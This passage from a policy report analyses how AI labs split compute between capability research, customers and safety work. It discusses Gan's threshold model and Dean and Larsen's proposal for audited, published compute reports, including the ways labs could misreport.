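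The best source of the extra chips depends on how much of the lab's compute customers would use once capability research is finished. Slowing that research delays better models, and it also delays the day when the research chips can be used to serve customers. If customers would then use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute, the delay does so much harm that the extra chips should come from those now serving customers. Below that level, at least some of them should come from capability research.

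This threshold moves easily. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the lab's compute, taking chips from it costs the lab less than taking them from customers, no matter how many chips customers could later use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that capability research there should give up compute for more safety work. But the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

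Gan's model also leaves out the problem that OpenAI's researchers faced, because it assumes a single lab with no interests of its own and a regulator who can see and enforce every division of compute. The model can help a government or a committed lab think about what to promise, but it can't show that a company would keep the promise under pressure.

### Publishing how a lab divides its compute

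Outsiders can't enforce a lab's promise about compute unless they know how the lab uses its compute. In August 2026, Altman said OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring (quoted by Mowshowitz), but he gave no amounts, so nobody outside could tell how much went to research. In September, six AI and chip companies agreed under a White House accord to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

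Dean and Larsen proposed a more detailed system on 17 November 2026. A lab would first log every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the type of chip, the hours used, and, for research, the code and data. It would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. The conversion would help safety researchers because a lab couldn't count an hour on an old chip as equal to an hour on a new one. Finally, the lab would publish the totals and an outside auditor would check them.

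The random sample of about 30 projects in each fortnightly report would reliably include large projects. If the draws were independent, a project with 10% of the compute for research outside the capability category would have a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. A project with 1% would appear in only about a quarter of reports, so it would be hard to follow from one report to the next, though it would almost certainly appear at least once within a year.

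Dean and Larsen recommend that labs publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a stronger law. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully. But they warn that executives could lie, that staff could hide work from their leaders, and that a lab could run capability research on chips outside the reporting system or report that research in the wrong category.

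The reports are mainly meant to verify a slowdown in capability research, which would not necessarily protect safety research. In one example, a lab cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The remaining 29% includes idle chips and misuse filters as well as safety research, so a lab could cut capability research without giving its slow safety projects any compute. A government or a customer could require a minimum amount of compute for these projects, and the reports would help show whether the lab had met it.

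Regular reports of this kind would probably have revealed the gap between OpenAI's pledge and its spending within months. OpenAI's leaders could still have refused the team's requests, but the public, the senators and the researchers OpenAI was trying to recruit would have been able to see the figures.
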